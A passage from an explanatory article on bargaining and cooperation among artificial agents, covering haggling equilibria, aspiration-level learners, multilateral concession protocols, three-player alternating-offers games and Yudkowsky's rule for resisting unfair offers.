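A prior that favours simple hypotheses makes simple patterns more likely, so strict alternation has an advantage over a schedule of seven visits to one pub and five to the other. The post connects this with Schelling's point that people coordinate on solutions that stand out. Most people choose ABC when asked to put the letters A, B and C in the same order as two strangers would.

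### Weak points in the argument

The agents must reach compatible demands and still have passwords left at that level. An agent that tracks all its hypotheses from round 0 can refute a password it was not trying to use. For example, an agent might defect in round 0, cooperate in round 1 as part of some ambitious pattern, and see the other agent defect. This refutes the password "defect", which the agent might have needed later.

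Long passwords are less likely to be entered by accident. An agent acting at random would enter a given three-action password about once in eight attempts, and a given twenty-action password about once in a million. But lists with long passwords are very long, and the proven bound on an agent's losses grows with the length of its list. The post suggests adding looser password hypotheses, which tolerate small deviations in the final pattern that do not change the hypothesis's value. It does not prove that enough of these hypotheses would remain.

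The agents must also start their patterns at the same point. Suppose both accept a pattern in which agent 2 defects in one round out of four, and they finish their passwords together. If each agent is equally likely to start at any of the pattern's four rounds, their starting points match only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one agent soon sees an unexpected defection. Permanent mutual cooperation avoids this problem because every round is the same, so equal splits may be easier to reach in this game than unequal ones.

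Haggling also depends on the agents choosing hypotheses optimistically. Many other learning algorithms explore by occasionally trying a random action, and a single random defection would refute the hypothesis on which the other agent's cooperation depends. The post calls the reliance on one type of algorithm the biggest obstacle to presenting haggling as a natural result of rational learning, and states the goal of replacing it with a more general condition.

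Mistakes cause the same damage. If an opponent returns cooperation but defects by accident in one round out of a hundred, its defections will eventually refute every finite-state hypothesis that promises more than 1. The haggling agent then gives up on an almost perfectly reliable partner. Probabilistic hypotheses could solve this, but the conjectures do not cover them.

### The reward for an ambitious prior

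A developer that wants a larger share has a reason to give its agent extra ambitious hypotheses. In the table, going from 10 to 15 per level raises agent 2's payoff from 2 to 2.25 if the agents settle as soon as their demands fit. If both developers do this, the agents return to (2, 2), but only after 45 refutations each instead of 30. If one developer uses 40 per level, its agent will probably get 1. Software negotiators that concede as time passes create a similar incentive to concede slowly, with the same risk that nobody gets a deal.

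Haggling therefore passes only part of the robustness test. The agents may have different priors and need not know each other's, so haggling assumes much less than Zeuthen's rule or Rubinstein's equilibrium. The security guarantee from ⊤ does not depend on the other agent's prior. But moderate differences between the priors shift the split, and large ones can eliminate all the gains from cooperation. Nobody has proved how similar the priors must be.

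### Kosoy's assessment and the open question

Kosoy later reviewed the post, noting that she was not impartial because she had guided its writing. She considers haggling equilibrium a new and interesting concept and a potentially important step towards understanding how agents interact. But she describes the argument that learners converge to it as quite informal, without even a rigorous conjecture so far. The two alternating agents illustrate the problem, since a precise conjecture would have to specify which lists it covers.

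She sees two ways to complete the theory. One is to prove that any agent that learns well enough will reach a haggling equilibrium with others like it. "Well enough" would be defined by requirements on a single agent, such as a limit on how much it loses compared with the best it could have secured. Developers would then get cooperation without planning for it. The other is to accept convergence to haggling equilibrium as an additional requirement, which only makes sense for agents that meet other agents, and to look for efficient algorithms that satisfy it.

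The guarantee in Proposition 1 is a single-agent requirement and is too weak to ensure efficiency. If two agents' passwords never match, both may defect forever while each still gets the value of its best true hypothesis, which is ⊤. So the first route needs a stronger requirement, and it is unclear whether a reasonable one exists.

Kosoy also takes seriously the less convenient possibility that agents fall into types and only agents of the same type have strong guarantees with each other. The reflective oracles used to solve the grain-of-truth problem work this way, because all the players must use the same oracle. She thinks it unlikely that no coherent theory of interacting agents exists.

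As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or precise restatement of either conjecture. Kosoy's later papers with Appel and with Pathak do not analyse two haggling agents.

### Learners with an aspiration level

Apparently no one has published experiments with haggling itself, but researchers have long studied simpler learners that start with high demands and lower them. Kosoy describes Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich's work on such learners as somewhat similar to hers. These learners "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

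*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) analyses two such players in repeated two-action games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A player changes its action only if its last payoff fell short of its aspiration level, and the size of the shortfall determines how likely it is to change. Aspirations follow experience and occasionally receive a small random shock. The paper proves that both players end up cooperating most of the time if aspirations change slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough.

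Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the method to more players and actions. In each round, their learner does the following:

1. If its payoff was at least its aspiration level, it repeats its action. Otherwise it picks its next action at random from all those available.
2. It sets its new aspiration level to λ × (old level) + (1 − λ) × (payoff).

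The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 makes the aspiration level change slowly. The learner needs to know only its own actions and payoffs, while a haggling agent must observe what the others do.

The table shows a possible run of the prisoner's dilemma with λ = 0.9 and both aspiration levels starting at 2.4.

| Round | Aspiration levels | Actions | Payoffs | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
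| 0 | 2.40, 2.40 | C, C | 2, 2 | Neither |
| 1 | 2.36, 2.36 | D, C | 3, 0 | Agent 1 |
| 2 | 2.42, 2.12 | D, D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 3 | 2.28, 2.01 | D, D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 4 | 2.15, 1.91 | C, D | 0, 3 | Agent 2 |
| 5 | 1.94, 2.02 | D, D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 6 | 1.84, 1.92 | C, C | 2, 2 | Both |

The agents happen to cooperate in round 0, but the payoff of 2 does not yet satisfy either. In round 1 agent 1 exploits agent 2 and tries to continue, but this fails as soon as agent 2 defects. By round 6 both levels have fallen below 2, so cooperation satisfies both agents and they repeat it forever. While both levels are between 1 and 2, no other outcome can satisfy both. If the levels fell below 1 before the agents settled on cooperation, they could settle on mutual defection instead. Slower learning makes this less likely.

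An aspiration level, unlike a haggling agent's demand, can rise again, as agent 1's does after round 1. The learner also keeps no record of what has failed, so it cannot run out of hypotheses.

### Experiments with social dilemmas

Stimpson and Goodrich tested their learner in a game where each of N agents divides M units of a resource between itself and the group. Agent i's payoff is

(average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M(1 − k)),

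where k is between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes, but each agent can always raise its own payoff by contributing less. With two agents, one unit each and k = 0.6, a lone contributor gets −0.25 and its partner gets 1.25, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

They compared three methods, each playing against copies of itself. Agents using Q-learning usually settled on contributing nothing. Agents that predicted the others' contributions did no better. In this game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so the predictions didn't affect the agents' choices. Pairs of satisficing agents did much better, and their average payoffs stayed fairly high even when each agent had up to 20 units to divide.

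Larger groups did worse. Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting and found that with ten agents and a moderate number of units, the average payoff fell towards 0.5. Agents that contribute at random also average 0.5, so the method had lost most of its advantage.

They also proved that a satisficing agent is likely to stop contributing if the others never contribute and its aspiration level starts at 0 or higher. With ten units and λ = 0.99, the probability that it learns to contribute nothing is at least 60 per cent. With λ = 0.999, the probability is above 99.99 per cent, but the agent takes about ten times as long to settle. They report a similar proof that agents with high and similar starting aspirations will probably learn to cooperate with each other.

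### Efficiency in other games

In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich (2004) proved that agents whose aspirations start high enough can make the probability of settling on a nearly efficient outcome as close to 1 as they like by choosing λ close enough to 1. An outcome is nearly efficient if no other combination of actions improves every agent's payoff by more than a small amount ε. The result holds for a large class of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the battle of the sexes.

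Crandall and Goodrich's worst-case formula shows how slow the learning may have to be. For the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.5, a probability of 99 per cent requires λ to be about 0.99, assuming that the agents can reach an efficient outcome throughout the search. If each agent has ten actions and the range of payoffs is the same, λ must be about 0.9996. Crandall and Goodrich note that most games need a lower λ than the formula gives.

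The guarantee can fail if an agent has an action that always pays reasonably well. A later report by the same researchers, Crandall and Goodrich (2008), *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, contains this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Row plays B | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

Once the row player's aspiration level has fallen to 3, playing A once satisfies that player permanently. The column player can then get at most 2, although payoffs of (4, 3) would be better for both.

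In their 2004 paper, Crandall and Goodrich also tested a version in which a satisfied agent occasionally raises its aspiration level to just above the best payoff it has seen. This restarts the search, so the agents can escape a poor outcome or adapt to a changed game. They used λ = 0.99 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an increase per round. In a two-agent social dilemma with four actions each, the agents settled on full cooperation 86.6 per cent of the time, closely related efficient outcomes 8.4 per cent, and inefficient ones 5 per cent.

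In the battle of the sexes, with the same payoffs as in the pub example, they settled on each of the two meeting places half the time, but did not alternate from one round to the next. At that rate of jumps, a pair stays with one outcome for about 500 rounds on average before one of them starts the search again.

Aspiration learners can restart as often as they like because a failed search doesn't use anything up. Haggling has no equivalent yet, because each interruption could permanently refute some of the other agent's passwords.

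### How an opponent can exploit aspirations

The same flexibility makes aspiration learners less secure. In their 2008 report, Crandall and Goodrich describe a tactic they call pumping. An opponent exploits the learner until its aspiration level is low enough for its safest action to satisfy it. Then the opponent lets it earn more for a while. The aspiration level rises, the safe action no longer satisfies the learner, and it starts trying risky actions again.

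In one example, action A gives the aspiration learner −9 or 4 depending on what the opponent does, B gives it 3 or 2, and C gives it 1.8 or 1. The learner could guarantee itself at least 2 by always playing B. WoLF-PHC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with no special knowledge of its opponent, learned to hold the aspiration learner below 2 when λ was 0.99, but not when λ was 0.999. An opponent that could see the learner's aspiration level could eventually trap it into settling for C.

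A haggling agent resists pumping because it never returns to a hypothesis it has refuted, so an opponent can disappoint it only a limited number of times, whatever the opponent does in between. To protect aspiration learners, Crandall and Goodrich developed a variant called SALT, which learns how far to raise its aspirations. They report a proof that, against any opponent, SALT secures nearly the best payoff that a fixed action can guarantee. They also report that copies of SALT reach efficient outcomes in the vast majority of games.

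### Later and related work

Napel (2002) applied aspiration levels to a situation closer to bargaining. In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, two players with aspiration levels repeatedly play a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. Napel showed that play becomes efficient in the limit but does not favour any particular division of the surplus. In his simulations, a player's average success was related to the settings that represent its character, much as a haggling agent's share depends on its prior.

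Players who keep the same partner have an advantage because they can settle into a pattern. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a large population whose members meet a new partner every period and share one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the average payoff. They describe the resulting cooperation as partial. The haggling post leaves open the problem of changing partners, where a password that worked with one partner does not work with the next.

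All of these learners are slow, and the experiments used small games with a fixed table of payoffs. Crandall later worked on learners that choose among ready-made strategies instead of single actions. The aim was to learn within a handful of rounds instead of thousands. Such learners are closer to haggling agents, which also choose between whole policies.

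## Three or more agents

Agents in a group cannot always reach a good deal by bargaining in pairs. Endriss gives the example of three agents in a circle, each holding one item. Each agent likes its left neighbour's item best, its own second best and its right neighbour's least. If an agent offers to swap with its left neighbour, the neighbour refuses because it would get the item it likes least. No pair can agree to trade, but all three would get their favourite item if each passed its own to the right.

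### What counts as a concession to a group

Endriss extends the monotonic concession protocol to three or more agents. The rounds work as they do for two agents, and the talks fail if nobody concedes in a round. The agents reach an agreement once one agent's proposal is at least as good for each of the others as their own current proposal.

With two agents, a concession is a proposal that the other agent prefers to the previous one. With three, a new proposal may be better for one of the other agents but worse for the other. Endriss compares seven definitions of concession for negotiations among more than two agents.

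| Type of concession | What the new proposal must do | Talks sure to end? | Free from deadlock? | Can the other agents check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Benefit every other agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | Benefit at least one other agent | No | Yes | If they report their gains |
| Pareto | Benefit at least one other agent and hurt none of them | Yes | No | If they report their gains |
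| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' payoffs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Raise the lowest payoff among the others | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Raise the product of the others' payoffs | Yes | Only if all deals give positive payoffs | No |
| Egocentric | Lower the proposer's own payoff | Yes | Yes | No |

For two agents, the first six definitions are equivalent. The egocentric one is also equivalent to them as long as no agent proposes a deal when another deal is at least as good for both agents and better for one.

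A deadlock is a position in which the agents have not agreed and none of them can make a legal concession. Suppose three agents have to give a prize to one of them, and the possible payoffs are (5, 1, 1), (1, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 5). Each agent proposes that it should win. Under the strong definition, the talks are already in deadlock, because no other deal is better for both of an agent's opponents. They are also in deadlock under the egalitarian definition, because at least one opponent gets 1 whatever the agent proposes.

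The weak definition is too permissive because agent 1 can move to (1, 5, 1), then to (1, 1, 5), then back again, and each move counts as a concession because it benefits one opponent. Under the Nash definition, agent 1 can concede by moving to (1, 5, 1), which raises the product of the others' payoffs from 1 to 5. But if losing were worth 0 instead of 1, that product would be 0 under every deal, and nobody could concede.

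Utilitarian concessions never lead to deadlock. If the agents have not agreed on the proposal with the highest total payoff, at least one agent prefers its own proposal. That agent can switch to the one with the highest total. Its own payoff falls while the total does not, so the sum of the others' payoffs must rise. However, this definition adds up different agents' payoffs, which makes sense only if they share a unit, such as money.

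### A deadlock with Pareto concessions

Pareto concessions can also lead to deadlock, but the example Endriss uses to show this does not work as printed. In it, agent 1 proposes (4, 3, 1) and the other two agents both propose (2, 2, 2). Agent 3 can make a Pareto concession by adopting agent 1's proposal, which raises the others' payoffs from 2 each to 4 and 3. A different set of proposals does lead to deadlock.

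| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's proposal | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2's proposal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3's proposal | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each proposal gives one agent less than it is asking for, so there is no agreement. Agent 1's proposal is also agent 3's favourite deal, so agent 3 loses if agent 1 changes it. Likewise, agent 2 cannot change its proposal without hurting agent 1, and agent 3 cannot change its proposal without hurting agent 2. If these are the only deals, no agent can make a Pareto concession.

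This position is odd because every agent would rather have someone else's proposal than its own. Every Pareto deadlock between three agents provably has this feature, so none can arise in the first round if all three open with their favourite deals. A strong deadlock can still arise in the first round when they open this way, as in the prize example.

Endriss considers deadlock a worse defect than endless talks. A designer can stop endless talks by tightening the definition of a concession, but can remove a deadlock only by loosening the definition. An earlier protocol by Wooldridge and colleagues required every concession to be both utilitarian and Pareto. It let agents escape deadlocks by backtracking to proposals that were not concessions, which in Endriss's view made the protocol non-monotonic.

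Checking whether an agent has conceded also becomes harder. In two-agent talks, each agent can tell from its own payoffs whether the other has conceded. In a group, this still works for strong concessions, because any agent that has not gained can object. For weak and Pareto concessions, the agents have to tell each other whether they gained, and they may lie. No single agent can see whether the sum, minimum or product of the agents' payoffs has risen. So none of the seven definitions guarantees together that the talks will end, that they will avoid deadlock and that concessions will be easy to check.

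### Who should concede next

Zeuthen's rule compares what each agent would lose by accepting the other's proposal. With several opponents, an agent can use the proposal that is worst for it. Its willingness to risk conflict is then

(payoff from its own proposal − payoff from the worst proposal) / (payoff from its own proposal),

where conflict is worth 0. The agent with the lowest ratio concedes.

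Endriss shows that this can fail when only three deals exist:

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Proposer's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's proposal | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2's proposal | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3's proposal | 8 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

Agent 1 has the lowest ratio, so it must concede. Its only alternatives are the other two proposals. If it adopts agent 2's proposal, agents 2 and 3 still each get 5 from the other's proposal, so their ratios stay at 0.5. Agent 1's ratio falls to 0, so it must concede again under the rule. The talks make no progress, although the others would each lose only 1 by accepting agent 1's first proposal.

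With two agents, the agent whose proposal has the lower Nash product always has the lower ratio, which is why Zeuthen's rule leads to the Nash solution. Here agent 1 has the lowest ratio but the highest product, 810 against 400 for each of the other two. One fix Endriss suggests is to pick the lowest ratio only among the agents that can make a useful concession. Agents 2 and 3 would then both move to (10, 9, 9).

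Another possible repair is to ignore the ratios and have the agent whose proposal has the lowest product concede. This also gives (10, 9, 9) here, but it doesn't always lead to the highest product. Suppose agent 1 proposes (5, 3, 3), agent 2 proposes (4, 2, 10) and agent 3 proposes (4, 10, 2). The products are 45, 80 and 80, so agent 1 should concede. But its proposal already gives agents 2 and 3 more than their own proposals do, 3 each instead of 2, so the talks end in agreement on the proposal with the lowest product. Endriss calls the case unrealistic because agents 2 and 3 did not open with their favourites, and leaves open whether it could arise in actual talks.

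### Three players who all have to agree

Rubinstein's game has a unique equilibrium for two players, but this result does not extend to three. Binmore and colleagues describe a counterexample by Shaked. Three players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the other two respond in order. If both accept, all three divide the pie as proposed. If either refuses, the next player makes a proposal one period later. When the players share a discount factor of at least 1/2, every division of the pie has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players agree on it immediately.

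Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the players all expect the division (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Player 1 makes the first proposal and might try (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which would triple player 2's share. The following strategies make player 2 refuse:

1. Each player proposes the expected division, and accepts an offer if it is at least 0.9 times that player's expected share.
2. If a proposer asks for more than its own expected share, the expectation changes before anyone responds. The players now expect the whole pie to go to one of the two responders, chosen from those whom the proposer offered less than half.
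3. The same rules then apply to the new expectation.

After player 1 proposes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the players may expect player 2 to get everything next period. That is worth 0.9 to player 2 now, so player 2 rejects the offered 0.3. Player 1 ends up with nothing and would have done better to accept its 0.1.

Player 3 has no reason to resist when player 2 then demands the whole pie. If player 3 refused and asked for a share, the expectation would change again in favour of another player, who would refuse in turn. Each threat is credible because another threat of the same kind supports it.

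The two-player proof can fail when a third player is added. It starts from the fact that a single responder accepts any offer above 0.9, which leaves the proposer at least 0.1. With two responders, the proposer might have to offer 0.9 to each, which is impossible, so the proof has no first bound to tighten. If the discount factor were 0.4, offering 0.4 to each responder would leave the proposer 0.2, and Shaked's threats would fail.

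If players ignore the past and always make the same proposal in the same position, only one equilibrium remains. It divides the pie in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², where δ is the discount factor. When δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. But Binmore and colleagues are wary of such restrictions. Under them, a player in a two-player game could have to keep expecting an even split from an opponent that had demanded 60 per cent every time.

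### Letting players leave with their shares

A change to the rules can restore uniqueness without this restriction. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, let any player who accepts an offer take that share and leave, while the others keep bargaining over the rest.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player who refuses makes the next proposal. Player 1 then offers 0.321 to each of the others and keeps 0.357. If player 3 accepts and player 2 refuses, players 1 and 2 bargain over the remaining 0.679 of the pie. Player 2 proposes first and gets 0.526 of what remains, or 0.357. That is worth 0.321 one period earlier, the same as player 1's offer. Player 2 can no longer be rewarded with the whole pie for refusing, because player 3 has already left with a share.

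The offers have to be public for the equilibrium outcome to be unique. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that there are again several equilibrium outcomes when each responder learns only its own share.

Two other rules give unique equilibrium payoffs. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003), the players bargain in a series of two-player sessions. After each session, one player leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next. The equilibrium is unique and approaches the Nash bargaining solution. Bargaining in pairs succeeds here, unlike in the circle of three items, because the player who stays can carry what is left into the next session. *Sequential Share Bargaining* still requires everyone to agree, but has the players settle their shares one at a time. Its equilibrium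 payoffs are unique for any discount factor, and agreement is immediate.

### How haggling agents form coalitions

A third agent makes haggling slower even when all the agents want the same outcome. They have to finish their passwords in the same round, and *Infra-Bayesian haggling* estimates that the number of combinations they may have to search grows as (N/α)^k, where k is the number of agents, N is the largest number of states in a hypothesis and α is the share of hypotheses that are passwords. With α = 0.1 and N = 20, three agents have 8 million combinations but only about a million passwords each. At N = 30, they have 27 million combinations and about a billion passwords each. The argument for eventual success therefore still works, but only with longer lists.

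When the agents want different outcomes, some of them can settle without the rest. According to the post, a group can form a coalition once its members can secure everything they currently demand, whatever the other agents do. The members then keep playing the strategy that secures these payoffs. Nothing they observe refutes their hypotheses, so they stop searching. The others have to adapt to this strategy and may form further coalitions among themselves.

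The coalition's strategy has to work even against outsiders who can predict it. Haggling agents follow fixed cycles, so an outsider could learn the cycle and respond to each move. A joint strategy that does well on average when two allies randomise together, as in matching pennies, might then fail. The post therefore counts only payoffs the coalition can secure even if the outsiders coordinate their actions with the coalition's. It suggests that more sophisticated learners might use cryptography to hide their joint plans.

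For more than two players, a haggling equilibrium divides the players into coalitions that form one after another and meet two conditions:

- Each coalition can secure its members' payoffs, given what earlier coalitions have locked in and whatever the remaining players do.
- When a coalition forms, no group of players who are still free could secure more for every one of its members. Otherwise, that group would have formed instead.

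### Two ways for haggling to go wrong

In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), each gets what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets 0, whatever he asked for. Any other combination gives everyone 0.

Alice, Bob and Charlie all start by demanding 3. If their demands fall at a similar pace, they all reach 2 at about the same time. Alice and Bob can now secure 2 each without Charlie, so they lock in, and the result is (2, 2, 0). All three would have preferred (3, 3, 1), which they could have reached if Charlie's demand had fallen to 1 while the other two were still demanding 3. But Alice and Bob are getting what they demand, so they have no reason to keep looking.

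This example shows that "more" in the second condition above has to mean more than the players were demanding when the coalition formed. At that moment all three demanded 2, and no deal gives everyone more than 2. If it meant more than their final payoffs, (2, 2, 0) would not count as stable, because the three players together could secure (3, 3, 1).

In another of the post's examples, three players share a cake, and each names another player as a partner. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3. All three begin by demanding 5/12, and the first two to match lock in. When each player is equally likely to be left out, a player who seeks a partner expects

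2/3 × 5/12 + 1/3 × 0 = 5/18,

or about 0.28, compared with 1/3 if nobody ever pairs up. The final division is efficient, since any other would make one of the two partners worse off. But before play begins, all three would prefer a rule against pairing.

No player can bring this about alone. Suppose player 1 names player 2, player 2 names player 3, and player 3 names player 1, so each gets 1/3. Player 1 can raise its payoff to 5/12 by naming player 3 instead, which leaves player 2 with nothing.

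In her review of the post, Kosoy asks whether every game has at least one efficient haggling equilibrium. She says that this is true for two players but that she does not know whether it is true for more. The example with Alice, Bob and Charlie has one, (3, 3, 1). Even if every game has one, that would not mean agents usually reach it, because the pace at which they lower their demands can lead them to a different outcome.

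### What a designer can rely on

The one-step protocol, which adopts the proposal with the highest Nash product, works for any number of agents if a trusted party knows all the payoffs. Endriss notes that it remains efficient and stable when every agent proposes its favourite among the deals with the highest product. No similar proof exists for his multilateral concession protocols, because he leaves a full analysis of strategies to later work. A designer who uses them can count only on the properties in the table of definitions. Utilitarian concessions suit agents that bargain over money under a trusted observer. If agents have to check one another, strong concessions are suitable, provided the designer has a plan for deadlocks.

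In alternating-offers bargaining, a designer should let agents leave with their shares and should make every share public. A unique equilibrium helps only if the agents find it, and learning agents do not reliably find it even with two players.

Requiring everyone's consent protects each agent but gives each a reason to commit to a high demand. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) studied bargaining in which players can declare before each vote that they will reject anything below a chosen threshold, and each declaration binds with some probability. They considered equilibria in which players ignore irrelevant parts of the past. Under unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under any majority or supermajority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient, but a majority can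 pass a deal that gives the remaining agents nothing.

A haggling agent keeps its individual guarantee in a group of any size, because its hypotheses can describe all the other players together. If it is patient enough, it gets at least about as much as its best fixed action would secure against everyone else. That amount may be very small when the others can act together. In the cake game it is 0, because the other two agents can name each other whichever partner the agent names.

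## What to do when demands stay incompatible

Agents can follow a concession protocol correctly and still end up with demands that no deal satisfies. This can happen when haggling agents have very different priors, or when each agent insists on what it considers fair. In the six-deal problem with lotteries, suppose A thinks Nash's solution is fair and B prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A claims 8, its payoff at (8, 6), and B claims 6.43, its payoff at (7.14, 6.43). No lottery gives them both what they claim, and if neither gives way, both get 0.

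### Why both claims are reasonable

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 7.14 and B 6.43 because each agent then gets the same fraction, about 71 per cent, of its greatest possible gain (10 for A and 9 for B).

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to Nash's condition that removing unchosen deals must not change the solution. They replaced it with monotonicity, which requires that B not end up with less if the set of possible deals changes so that, for every payoff A might get, the best payoff left for B is at least as high as before.

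Nash's solution can leave an agent worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose agents A and B can choose payoffs of (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) or any lottery over them. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select (75, 75). Then a new deal worth (100, 70) becomes available. Nash's solution moves to the new deal, so B loses 5 although its opportunities have only improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery worth about 76.9 to each agent. An agent can therefore reject Nash's solution on principle, without trying to exploit anyone.

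### Van Damme's procedure

A procedure for settling such disputes comes from van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. It works as follows:

1. Each agent names a bargaining solution, which it must use throughout.
2. Each agent claims the payoff that its own solution gives it.
3. If the claims are incompatible, the agents remove every outcome that gives either of them more than it claimed.
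4. They apply the same two solutions to the outcomes that remain, and repeat.

The table shows the procedure for the six-deal problem.

| Step | Highest payoffs still available to A and B | A's solution selects | B's solution selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 9 | (8, 6) | (7.14, 6.43) |
| 2 | 8 and 6.43 | (8, 6) | (7.67, 6.16) |
| 3 | 8 and 6.16 | (8, 6) | (7.87, 6.06) |
| 4 | 8 and 6.06 | (8, 6) | (7.95, 6.03) |

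The first cut lowers A's highest payoff by 20 per cent and B's by 29 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on these highest payoffs, so B's claim falls, and it keeps falling at each step, approaching 6. A's claim stays the same because the cuts never remove (8, 6) and Nash's solution does not depend on the deals they do remove.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* allows the agents to name any solution that meets Nash's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and independence from payoff units. The solution must also satisfy risk sensitivity, which means that an agent does no worse if its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

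Van Damme proved that naming Nash's solution is then optimal for both agents. An agent that names it gets its Nash payoff in the limit, whichever permitted solution the other agent names. Since both agents can secure their Nash payoffs and no outcome is better for both, every equilibrium of the procedure leads to Nash's solution.

The theorem depends on excluding stubborn rules. If B could name the rule "always choose B's favourite deal", it would claim 9 at every step. A would keep claiming 8, and the claims would stay incompatible. The symmetry condition excludes this rule, but a developer could still build an agent that uses it.

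B also has a principled reason to refuse the procedure. B judges a deal's fairness partly by how much each agent could have hoped to get, and the cuts remove this information. Nash's solution is unaffected because it doesn't use this information. The theorem therefore shows what agents should name once they have accepted the procedure, but it gives a supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution little reason to accept it.

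### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can also protect its idea of fairness without a joint procedure. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain the agent considers fair.

In his example, two agents get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. The first considers (12, 12) fair and the second considers (11, 13) fair. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. It can accept (10, 11) without creating this incentive, because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would get under the split the first considers fair. The second agent can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since the first gets less than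 11. Both agents still get more than the 8 they would get without cooperating.

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of acceptable outcomes in advance, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Each step down the list is less fair to the agent and also worse for the other side, so these steps would not be concessions under the monotonic concession protocol.

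For take-it-or-leave-it offers, Yudkowsky later gave the principle a probabilistic form. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer expects less than it would get from a fair one. Suppose two agents divide 10, the responder considers 5 each fair, and the proposer offers it 4. The proposer would keep 6, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, which it could have had for certain by offering an even split.

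| Offer to the responder | Acceptance probability must be below | Responder expects just under | Proposer expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5 |

An offer of 4 gives the responder about 1.67 less than an even split would, and leaves the proposer almost as well off. The rule lowers the proposer's payoff by about 1 and the responder's by about 0.67 compared with certain acceptance. The responder takes this loss to remove the incentive to make unfair offers, and benefits only if proposers know about the rule and respond to it. Against an obstinate type that always offers 4, the responder would do better to accept every time.

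Both agents lose little under this rule when their disagreement is honest and small. In the six-deal problem, suppose B offers (7.14, 6.43) and A considers (8, 6) fair. A accepts with probability just under 6/6.43, or 93 per cent. A then expects about 6.67 and B about 6, much more than they would get in a permanent standoff.

### How large the penalty should be

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Stuart Armstrong proposed a version without a penalty, in which each agent receives the share that the other considers fair for it. In the example with (12, 12) and (11, 13), this gives (11, 12), which is better for both agents than (10, 11). In the six-deal problem, it gives (7.14, 6).

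The objection is that an agent's claim then affects only the other side's payoff. In the six-deal problem, B gets 6 whatever it says A deserves, as long as the two shares are compatible, so B loses nothing by naming a lower share for A. A slightly spiteful agent would do so. Even a small penalty removes B's indifference.

One commenter considered a population in which some agents accept unfair deals, which makes unfair offers more attractive. If half the responders always accept an offer of 4, the others must accept it less than 2/3 of the time, rather than less than 5/6, to make it unprofitable on average. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises Yudkowsky's principle by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

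### The need to know the other side's payoffs

To calculate the acceptance probability, the responder must know what the proposer gains from the unfair offer, what it would gain from the fair one, and what it gets if refused. Yudkowsky warns that the calculation must include the proposer's costs and other opportunities.

For example, suppose the proposer who offered 4 could get 2 elsewhere after a refusal. If the responder accepts 5/6 of the time, the proposer expects 6 × 5/6 + 2 × 1/6 = 5.33, which is now more than the 5 it would get from an even split. To prevent this, the responder would have to accept the unfair offer less than 75 per cent of the time.

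A proposer can also lie about its payoffs. If it falsely claims a cost of 2, the total gain appears to be 8 instead of 10. An offer of 4 then looks like an even split, so the responder is certain to accept and the proposer keeps 6. The rule removes the incentive to misstate what is fair, but agents can still gain by misstating their own payoffs.

### Safe Pareto improvements

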